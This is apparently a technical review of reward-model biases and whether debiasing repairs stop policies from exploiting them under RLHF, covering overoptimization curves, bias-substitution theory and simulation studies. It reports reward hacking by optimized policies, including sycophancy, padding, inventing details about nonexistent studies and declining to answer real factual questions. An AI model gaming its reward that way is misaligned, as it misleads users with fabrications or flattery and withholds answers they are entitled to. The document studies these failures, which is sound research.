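# Do debiased reward models resist exploitation when a policy is optimized against them?

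## Reward models, their biases and what counts as resisting exploitation

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of AI assistants train reward models on human comparisons between responses, then use the scores to train a language model toward responses that people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A landmark example is InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022.

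Reward models have biases that researchers now know fairly well. They often give higher scores to responses that are long, use lists and bold type, agree with the user or sound sure, whether or not these features improve the answer. A language model in training can then raise its score by adding these features without improving its answers. Many groups have responded by building debiased reward models, which they train or edit so that the score depends less on one named feature. These often look better on a fixed set of test responses, but they may still fail during optimization, because the language model moves toward whatever scores well, including text unlike anything in the test set.

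### From comparisons to scores

Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those picks to scores. It sets the probability that response A beats response B on the same prompt to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the choices that annotators really made come out as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and train the result on the comparisons.

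Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score on a prompt changes nothing. The label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred a reply. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, someone asks who the South African president is. One system answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a caution about checking recent sources. The annotator prefers the second reply, which is correct but also longer and more polished, and a reward model can't determine from the comparison which of these qualities led to the choice. Any feature that is more common in preferred replies makes the annotators' choices easier to predict, so training gives it weight.

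### Why length, lists, agreement and confidence earn credit

Reward models' biases come partly from the human preference labels they are trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a data collection used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one response used list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, winning responses average 192 words and losing ones 160.

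Reward models then exaggerate patterns in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed, then compared people's choices with those of reward models. Across five features, the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The human sample was small, with 100 pairs per feature and three judgments per pair. Disagreement also varied by feature. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists.

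Very little data can produce such a bias. Zhang and colleagues deleted every example with list formatting from a preference data set and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the list version of a response higher 51% of the time, which is close to neutral. When they added pairs in which a list beats the same text without one, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. A reward model with no bold type in its preference data still scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time, and adding the same share of pairs favoring bold raised that to 88%.

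Reward models can learn to favor agreement in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if annotators favor answers that affirm what the user already believes, the fitted reward can favor them too, even when the belief is false. The bias toward a confident tone seems to come more from annotators' dislike of doubt than from a liking for emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities and found an average score of 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers with emphatic phrases and −1.86 for hedged ones. The model penalized hedges heavily even though, in the human data behind it, they appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, a small difference. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar bias toward high stated confidence, regardless of response quality.

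Newer reward models are still biased, though no longer all in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge. An older model favored wordy solutions to school mathematics problems, while several recent ones gave wordy correct solutions lower scores, sometimes below those of concise wrong ones. Fein and colleagues connect this penalty to training data that developers had curated against verbosity. Trying to remove a length bias can therefore leave the opposite bias.

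### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model that developers optimize, and the reference policy is the model they start from. Developers measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They sample responses from the policy, divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

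Best-of-n needs no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

If u is a response's percentile by score among the reference policy's responses, the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) on the interval from 0 to 1, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives the formula log n − (n−1)/n. This is about 3.2 nats at n = 64 (4.16 − 0.98) and only about 5.9 at n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound, and a loose one in some cases. For example, best-of-n can move a policy with two equally likely outputs by at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The bound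 is close to the actual value when the same response rarely appears twice among the n samples.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the average score on prompts x and responses y, minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref. If nothing limited the policy's flexibility, the solution would be

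π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL coefficient β sets how hard the score pulls. With β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 2.7; with β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a larger value means stronger optimization.) Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A debiasing step that stretches or shrinks the scores therefore also changes the strength of the optimization, even if nobody touches the coefficient.

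Developers approach this solution with several algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, raises the probability of those that beat a learned estimate of the expected score, and limits the size of each update.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the learned estimate and compares each response with the average of a group sampled for the same prompt.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains no separate reward model; it rearranges the formula for π* so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the scores, and fits them to the preference pairs directly.

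### The overoptimization curve

The standard picture of what goes wrong comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the study required, so Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its score, the gold reward, stood in for true quality and was not optimized. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the larger model. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model's score, the proxy reward, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked both rewards.

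Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward kept rising during optimization, while gold reward rose at first, flattened and then fell. Researchers call this later stage overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, gold reward followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a describes the early gain and b the decay. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held in a new experiment up to n = 60,000.

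Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data gave higher gold reward. A KL penalty did not raise the curve of gold reward against KL divergence and only stopped the policy earlier along it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so comparing the two methods at equal KL is unreliable.

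They use bias to explain why gold reward falls. In their analysis, ordinary random error in the proxy would slow the rise of gold reward but not turn it into a fall. A fall requires the proxy's errors to get worse as responses leave the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra words stopped helping, and the policy would learn to write longer answers. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have served better.

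If this is right, a reward model without the length bias should delay the fall. Much debiasing work rests on that hope, but an early result gives reason for caution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related algorithms, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward, and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

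The amount of preference data also limits how far optimization can raise the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their derivation treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw, so no shared feature such as length can mislead the reward model. The limit appears even under this assumption, so the part of the curve it explains doesn't show whether debiasing worked.

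### How developers debias

Some debiasing methods change the training data. One method trains the reward model on counterfactual pairs, which are versions of a response that differ mainly in the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, rewrote rejected answers to be wordier or more flattering and still labeled them as rejected. Another method, data balancing, filters or reweights the comparisons until the feature is about as common in preferred responses as in rejected ones.

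Other debiasing methods change how the reward model learns. Some give it separate output heads for quality and for the feature, and developers discard the feature head before they use the model. Causal regularizers add a penalty to the training loss when the score depends on the feature while quality stays the same.

A reward model can also be corrected after training. Score calibration estimates how the score varies with the unwanted feature and subtracts that trend. Fein and colleagues removed a direction inside the model. They averaged its internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, took the difference between the averages, and deleted that component before the model computed its score. Explicit penalties, the bluntest method, subtract a set amount from the score for every token in the response.

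On fixed tests, such repairs help on average but can make reward models worse on particular features. Using counterfactual pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues lowered their reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not favored either feature more than people did, so there was no excess preference for the repair to remove.

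### Three tests

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out what a developer should measure before claiming that a repair has worked. Their recommendations lead to three questions about any debiased reward model:

1. Does gold reward stay higher than with the standard reward model as optimization grows?
2. Do untargeted features stay put?
3. Does the result hold for another reference policy?

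Gold reward should be reported as a curve over n, because a debiased model could be ahead at n = 4 and behind at n = 64. The gold standard must also be trustworthy. It can be a stronger reward model, a judge model, a correctness check or human ratings, and each fails in different ways. Gao and colleagues point out that their design cannot detect a mismatch between the gold model and what people want. If the gold model also favors long answers, a policy that pads its answers will appear to have improved. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask for a judge that does not share the specification of the reward being optimized.

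Untargeted features are features other than quality that the repair was not meant to neutralize. They matter because they tend to be correlated with the targeted feature. After a length repair, for example, a policy may drift toward a more confident tone with no gain in true quality, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. In overcorrection, quality falls without any such drift because the repair removed useful signal or reversed the bias. Gold reward alone is not enough to distinguish bias substitution from overcorrection, and it can even rise while another feature drifts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, though finding no drift in the tracked features does not rule out drift in others.

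The reference policy matters because both best-of-n and the formula for π* reweight responses that it already produces. A flaw in the reward model does little harm if the policy rarely writes text that triggers it. Another policy may write such text often, so the same repair can succeed with one policy and fail with the other. Lamparth and colleagues ask for separate results for at least two reference policies from different model families.

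## What theory predicts when one bias is removed

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the success of a repair can depend entirely on the reference policy. In their example, the reward model, the repair and the test data stay the same while a developer optimizes four different reference policies. Average true quality rises for two of them and falls for the other two. The proof uses little more than averages and covariances, and the same algebra gives a general rule for how any edit to a reward model will affect a policy.

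Under earlier definitions, reward hacking depends on whether optimizing a given proxy reward produces an acceptable policy. Lamparth and colleagues study the edit that turns one proxy into another, so they can ask whether the edit removed a bias or only changed which bias the policy shows.

### Subtracting one feature from the score

A feature here is any number computed from a prompt and a response, such as a word count or a rating of how confident the text sounds. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if its value makes no difference to the expected true reward once the prompt and all the other features are known. They call every other feature structurally relevant. Both definitions apply to the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers test the reward model.

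Linear reliance measures how much the score depends on each feature. It is the set of weights g₁, …, g_K for which the sum g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K comes closest to the score r on the audit data, in mean squared error. In matrix form,

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

where Φ is the column of features φ₁, …, φ_K. This is an ordinary least-squares regression without an intercept, so the weights depend on the audit data as well as on the reward model.

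The single-feature correction subtracts the fitted contribution of the targeted feature i:

r′ = r − g_i φ_i.

On the audit data, the corrected score does not rely on feature i and relies on every other feature exactly as much as before. A developer who fits a length correction on a test set and then checks the same set for length reliance will therefore always find that the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues' broader definition covers any edit that reduces reliance on the target. A fixed penalty per token has the same form as the correction, but the developer picks the weight by hand instead of estimating it.

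### Six possible outcomes

Suppose a developer optimizes the same reference policy twice with the same KL coefficient β, once against r and once against r′. Lamparth and colleagues compare the two policies by their average true reward and their average value of each spurious feature the correction did not target. Combining these comparisons gives six possible outcomes.

| Change in true reward | No drift in untargeted spurious features | Drift in at least one |
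|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for clean success, because quality improves while another feature drifts. In a silent non-op, the edit changes the scores but not the measured averages. The KL divergence between the two optimized policies then shows whether the edit changed the policy at all.

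Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting a fraction of g_i φ_i, and varying that fraction between 0 and 1, to find out whether an overcorrection subtracted too much or removed useful signal. If some fraction gives higher true reward than no correction, a weaker correction solves the problem. If none does, the correction removed useful signal, and weakening it only reduces the harm.

### Four reference policies, one set of test data

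In the example used in the proof, each response has a length L, confidence C and quality Q. The true reward is Q, and the proxy reward is r = L + C + Q. In the audit data, the three features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy's reliance on each feature is therefore 1, and correcting for length leaves r′ = C + Q.

The reference policy also produces normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. But in its responses length may covary with confidence and with quality, while confidence and quality do not covary with each other. For a reference policy with covariance matrix Σ and a score with feature weights c, completing the square in the formula for π* shows that the optimized policy is again normal, with the same Σ and a new mean of

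Σc/β.

Set β = 1. Before the correction, c = (1, 1, 1), so average confidence is 1 + cov(L, C) and average quality is 1 + cov(L, Q). After it, c = (0, 1, 1) and both averages are 1. The correction therefore changes

- confidence by −cov(L, C)
- quality by −cov(L, Q)

and lowers length by 1. Four pairs of covariances give four different outcomes.

| cov(L, C) | cov(L, Q) | Confidence, before → after | Quality, before → after | Outcome |
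|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

Average confidence and quality after the correction are the same in every row. The rows differ only in the effect that rewarding length had before the correction. If a policy's longer answers tend to be worse, rewarding length lowers quality, and removing that reward helps. If its longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length raises quality as a side effect, and the policy loses that benefit when the reward is removed. Length is still spurious by definition in this case, because it adds nothing to true reward once quality is known.

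This example proves the insufficiency theorem. For any β, there are four reference policies whose audit data have the same joint distribution of proxy, corrected proxy, true reward and features, but whose optimized policies fall into the four outcomes in the table. All four cases must therefore have the same ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, accuracy after controlling for style, linear reliance, and any other score that depends only on the audit data. Even a developer who knows the true reward of every audit response can't tell the cases apart from these data, and adding test pairs or tracking more features on the same data doesn't help.

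The theorem shows that audit scores can fail completely, not that they usually do. It also relies on reference policies that differ from the audit data. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can weight each response by exp(r/β), then by exp(r′/β), and estimate the averages of both optimized policies without training either. Lamparth and colleagues count this as a way of evaluating the optimized policy. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely writes, because a few samples then receive most of the total weight. The theorem is therefore a more serious problem for public benchmarks with fixed responses than for a developer who tests on fresh samples from the policy in question.

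### Confidence can fall as well as rise

A policy that is no longer rewarded for length can become less confident, although the term "bias substitution" suggests the opposite. In the table's example of harmful substitution, confidence falls from 1.5 to 1. The term covers drift in either direction, and the score gives confidence a weight of 1 both before and after the correction. At a fixed β, confidence rises only if it covaries negatively with length. With a covariance of −0.5, for instance, it would rise from 0.5 to 1.

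A negative covariance is plausible for real policies, because hedges make an answer longer and less confident. Lamparth and colleagues give this explanation for why a length penalty raised stated confidence in their training run. They also examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. If a policy's responses follow this pattern, removing credit for length should make it more likely to agree with users.

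However, a language model decided which of these responses counted as endorsements, and Lamparth and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the link between length and agreement reverses when human and model judges disagree. The sign of the covariance can therefore depend on who labels the feature, so a developer has to measure it for the policy at hand.

### Reward scale and the KL budget

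The correction also changes the scale of the scores, and so the strength of the optimization at a fixed β. In the audit data of the example, the mean square of the score falls from 3 to 2. In general it changes by

−g_i (g_i G_ii + 2 Σ_{j≠i} G_ij g_j),

where G_ij is the audit average of φ_iφ_j. The change can be positive if the targeted feature covaries negatively with features that the score favors. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the weights are 0.5 for length and 1 each for confidence and quality, and length has covariances of −0.6 and −0.4 with them. Removing length then raises the mean square from 1.25 to 2.

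Ranking accuracy cannot detect this, because multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the rankings unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove this as a second limit on tests that use only rankings. They recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a repair. They also define a normalized correction, which multiplies r′ by a constant so that its mean square on the audit data matches that of r.

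Holding the KL divergence fixed instead of β also separates the two effects. Lamparth and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the calculations in the rest of this subsection are original to this report. In the normal example, the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is cᵀΣc/(2β²). With independent features and β = 1, this is 1.5 nats before the correction and 1 nat after it, so the corrected reward model moves the policy less. Lowering β to about 0.82 restores the 1.5 nats, and the shifts in confidence and quality each grow from 1 to about 1.22, the square root of 3/2.

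At a fixed β, the correction would have left confidence and quality unchanged, since neither covaries with length. At a fixed KL budget, the share that had gone to length now goes to confidence and quality. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "substitution", and it doesn't require the features to covary.

The same calculation changes some of the earlier verdicts.

| cov(L, C), cov(L, Q) | KL budget (nats) | Confidence, before → after | Quality, before → after | Outcome at fixed KL |
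|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 → 1.22 | 1 → 1.22 | Contaminated success |
| 0, −0.5 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 → 1.22 | 0.5 → 1.22 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 1.25 → 1.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0, 0.5 | 2 | 1 → 1.41 | 1.5 → 1.41 | Harmful bias substitution |

With covariances of 0.5 and 0.25, harmful substitution becomes a clean success, because its loss of quality came entirely from weaker optimization. With covariances of 0 and 0.5, overcorrection becomes harmful substitution, because most of the lost quality returns but confidence now rises. Identical audit data still lead to different outcomes, so the problem that the insufficiency theorem identifies remains.

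The right comparison depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the samples, so the scale of the score has no effect. In the normal example, best-of-n shifts each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by the score's standard deviation and multiplied by a constant that depends on n. These shifts are proportional to those at a fixed KL budget, so the second table gives the right outcomes for best-of-n at any n above 1. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that GRPO also cancels the scale, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. PPO does approximately the same if the developer rescales rewards by their spread in each batch. Without such rescaling, reinforcement learning with a fixed β follows the first table. The same debiased reward model could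 therefore pass a best-of-n test and fail in a training run, or the reverse.

Removing one of two biases can also lower quality when removing both would raise it. With covariances of 0 and 0.5 and a budget of 2 nats, the biased score gives an average quality of 1.5 and the length-corrected score gives 1.41. A score that also removes the confidence bias equals the true reward and gives 2. However, a comparison at a fixed β can make a better reward model look worse. At β = 1, the perfect score gives only 1, less than the biased score, because it moves the policy by only half a nat.

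### What samples from the optimized policies add

The sufficiency theorem, the positive counterpart of the insufficiency theorem, states that a developer can always identify the outcome if they have samples from the policies optimized with r and with r′, know the true reward, and have a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by differences between averages over the two sets of samples. The theorem is useful mainly because it specifies what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and say that none had been reported with all of these measurements.

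Differences measured from samples are never exactly zero, so a developer has to set a tolerance for each feature. Lamparth and colleagues suggest basing it on the standard error. Under their rule, the developer concludes that there is drift if the difference for any single feature exceeds its tolerance, with no adjustment for the number of features tested. Testing many features will therefore produce some false alarms, which they accept in order to miss fewer real cases of substitution.

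The theorem also covers DPO, because the classification depends only on the policies before and after the repair. For DPO, the insufficiency theorem applies only to edits of the reward that the policy implies.

Both theorems depend on a known list of spurious features, which preference data alone cannot supply. Length is hard to classify because extra words sometimes add substance. If length carries some information about quality, it is structurally relevant under the definition, and drift in length no longer counts as substitution. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their scheme will miss some cases for this reason.

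The outcomes also depend only on averages. If a policy becomes much more confident in half its answers and less confident in the other half by the same amount, its average confidence stays the same, so the change does not count as drift in the taxonomy. Lamparth and colleagues consider this a minor gap because the known biases in length, confidence and agreement mostly appear in averages.

The choice of audit data can also change the correction. It doesn't in the example above, because the score is a weighted sum of the listed features, so the regression recovers the same weights from any audit data. Real reward models are not that simple. Lamparth and colleagues add a length-squared term to the proxy, with β = 4 and covariances of 0.3 and 0.2 between length and the other two features. The outcome then depends on the average length in the audit data, even with the same reward model and reference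 policy. If average length is 0, the estimated reliance on length is 1, and subtracting it lowers confidence by 0.15 and quality by 0.10, which is harmful substitution. If average length is −1.5, the score mostly falls as length grows in the audit data, and the estimated reliance is about −1.4. Subtracting this negative estimate adds credit for length, which raises confidence by 0.21 and quality by 0.14, so the outcome is contaminated success.

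### The covariance rule

The changes in the example are a case of a rule that applies to any edit of a reward model. Let Δr be the new score minus the old one, and consider the rewards r + tΔr as t goes from 0 to 1. At each t, the optimized policy has probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp((r + tΔr)/β). On a given prompt, the derivative of the log-probability of a response is its Δr minus the policy's average Δr, divided by β. Multiplying this by a feature f and averaging over responses gives

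d/dt E_t[f] = Cov_t(f, Δr)/β.

Adding up these small changes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change. If the covariance stays roughly constant along the way, then

change in f ≈ κ · (average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr)), with κ = 1/β.

In the three-feature example, removing length means Δr = −L. The covariance of −L with confidence is −cov(L, C), and its covariance with quality is −cov(L, Q). With β = 1, these equal the changes found earlier. The rule is exact in this example because a linear score shifts the mean of a normal distribution without changing its covariances.

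Wang and colleagues use this rule to forecast the effect of an edit before training. They need only samples from the current policy and their scores under the old and new reward models, not a list of the features that the edit affects. If f is the gold reward, the rule predicts whether the edit will improve quality. For GRPO, they divide each score by its standard deviation on the prompt before taking the difference.

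The covariance has to be computed within prompts, because the policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. If hard questions get both longer answers and higher scores, length and score will correlate across the whole data set, even when length has no effect on the reward model's scores for answers to the same question. A correction fitted to the pooled data would then penalize length even though the policy gains no reward from longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues offer a version of their correction that avoids this by first subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and the features.

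For a feature that is either present or absent, the rule takes an even simpler form. If a share p of the responses to a prompt have the feature, then

Cov(f, Δr) = p(1 − p) · (mean Δr with the feature − mean Δr without it).

If an edit favors the feature by one point, the covariance is 0.25 for a policy that shows the feature half the time and about 0.02 for one that shows it 2% of the time, so the edit initially has a much weaker effect on the second policy.

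Multiplying the change in each feature's credit by the covariances between features can predict the effect of an edit only if the score is a plain sum of feature credits. Wang and colleagues found that it isn't. In 18,537 responses from their policies, deleting headers and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. An edit aimed at headers may also change how the reward model scores long answers that contain them, which a list of formatting credits would not show.

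The factor κ equals 1/β only if training reaches the optimum. Early in training, each update moves a feature by roughly the learning rate η times its covariance with the reward, and β hardly matters. Wang and colleagues join the two cases in one formula for a single feature after s steps,

κ(s) = (1 − exp(−ηβs))/β,

which starts out as ηs and levels off at 1/β. In their runs with β = 0.005, the fitted values after 200 steps were between 41 and 49, where the optimum would give 200. Theorems about the optimum may therefore overstate how far a trained policy actually moves, even when they get the direction right.

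For large edits, the direction can be wrong too. Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for the change from a reference policy to an optimized one, and the same algebra applies to an edit if the old optimized policy is the starting point:

change in f = Cov_old(f, exp(Δr/β)) / E_old[exp(Δr/β)].

When Δr/β is small, the exponential is nearly linear and the formula reduces to the covariance rule. When Δr/β is large, a few responses whose scores rose sharply can outweigh the rest. Shapira and colleagues show that a feature that lowers the score on average can still become more common under strong optimization if the rare responses with the highest scores have it. For best-of-n, they replace the exponential with a response's score percentile raised to the power n − 1, which also gives the top responses more weight as n grows. A forecast based on a modest number of ordinary samples may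 miss these responses entirely.

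## Simulations where the true reward is known

The covariance rule and the six outcomes both depend on the true reward, which nobody can compute for ordinary text. Simulations avoid this problem by using Gao and colleagues' design, in which a strong reward model stands in for the true reward and labels the training data for a weaker proxy. Researchers score checkpoints with both models to measure how much of each gain in proxy reward is also a gain in true reward.

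The proxy in such a simulation is trained on labels from the strong model instead of human labels, so its biases are errors in learning from the strong model. These experiments can therefore test whether a repair fixes such errors, but not whether it removes a bias that the strong model learned from human labels.

### InfoRM's gold-reward curves

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, used this design to test a reward model that should discard irrelevant features without anyone having to name them. InfoRM first turns a response into a random vector, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and computes the score from a sample of that vector. Training favors vectors that predict the preference label and penalizes any other information they carry about the responses. If S is the vector, X the responses and Y the label, the objective is to maximize

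I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The β here sets the cost of irrelevant information and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.

This objective keeps whatever predicts the labels. If annotators favor long answers, length predicts their choices, so the objective keeps it. The method should therefore work best against patterns that appear by chance in a limited data set.

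In the simulation, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled responses to 20,000 instructions. Miao and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against proxies with between 70 million and 1.4 billion. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

With a standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, gold reward fell late in training while proxy reward kept rising, and flipped labels made this worse. With InfoRM, both rewards rose until the end of the run, with or without flipped labels. A KL penalty also helped the standard model, but coefficients above 0.001 limited gold reward, and InfoRM performed better at every setting tested.

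A curve that is still rising when the run ends might have peaked in a longer run. Flipping labels at random also adds noise, whereas a length bias is a consistent error in one direction, so the result is better evidence about overfitting than about the biases that most repairs target.

Miao and colleagues also tested InfoRM on real human preferences, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended those tests to four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No gold reward exists for such data, so they tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those of the model that training started from. Policies trained against a standard reward model got worse late in training. Policies trained with InfoRM held steady on prompts that asked for help, and they wrote shorter answers, so the method seems to weaken a length bias in practice.

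On prompts that test harmlessness, however, InfoRM's policies also declined somewhat. For two of the four base models, they lost more comparisons on these prompts than they won against policies trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues suppressed the decline by penalizing responses whose vectors lie far from those of the reference policy, although the simulation had given no sign that such a penalty was needed.

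### Equal accuracy, opposite failures

InfoRM's curves show whether gold reward falls, but not which features the policy exploited. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such features in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against a proxy reward model from each family. The gold reward was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters. They expressed proxy and gold rewards in standard deviations and called the difference between them "rent". Each proxy picked the better response in 79.8% of held-out pairs.

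The policies trained for 600 steps with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other samples on the same prompt. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. But gold reward levelled off and fell at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. A policy can evidently exploit its reward model heavily without its answers getting worse during training, so a flat gold curve is weak evidence that a reward model resists exploitation.

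The two proxies led to very different behavior. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30%, but they also left 67% and 98% of real factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. They typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Neither problem was visible in the accuracy figures, which were identical.

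Much of the exploitation also lay outside the usual list of biases. Wang and colleagues wrote eight scripts that each delete only one feature, such as formatting, repeated sentences, closing summaries or disclaimers, and measured how much the proxy–gold gap shrank. Together, the scripts accounted for 6% to 30% of the growth in the gap. Length accounted for another 14% to 30%, although that estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. At least half of the gap therefore remained unexplained, and a reward model with all of these biases removed could still leave a policy much to exploit.

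Some exploits also take time to appear. When the Qwen policy was trained against the Qwen proxy, at step 100 deleting formatting made the gap larger, but by step 600 formatting explained 35% of the gap's growth. Under best-of-n, which only chooses among responses the starting policy already writes, formatting contributed nothing.

### Length penalties, ensembles and audits

Wang and colleagues tried several fixes on the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy. One subtracted a length penalty. Another used an ensemble, giving each response the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores.

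Wang and colleagues also tried audits. A random audit replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward on a fixed share of samples and subtracts a penalty if the gap between the two is too large. A targeted audit checks a response when the Qwen proxy scores it much higher than the Llama proxy does. Because both kinds feed gold reward into training, the team judged the results mainly by how often two language-model judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's.

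| Repair | Judges' win rate | Gold reward | Share of proxy gain without gold gain | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 1.67 | 41% | 424 |
| Length penalty | 60.4% | 1.27 | 60% | 152 |
| Lower of two proxies | 61.4% | 1.78 | 22% | 728 |
| Random audits of 2%, heavy fines | 67.2% | 1.72 | 20% | 479 |
| Random audits of 20%, light fines | 71.4% | 1.90 | 11% | 504 |
| Targeted audits | 73.1% | 1.67 | 5% | 470 |
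| Gold reward on every sample | 75.7% | 2.24 | −26% | 525 |

The length penalty is the only one of these repairs that targets a named bias, and it did worst. Gold reward and the judges' win rate were both lower than with no repair, and a larger share of the remaining proxy gain was empty. Wang and colleagues chose the size of the penalty from runs of 150 steps, in which it kept answers close to their original length of 240 tokens. By step 600, the same penalty had cut answers to 152 tokens. This looks like overcorrection, caused partly by choosing the penalty from short runs.

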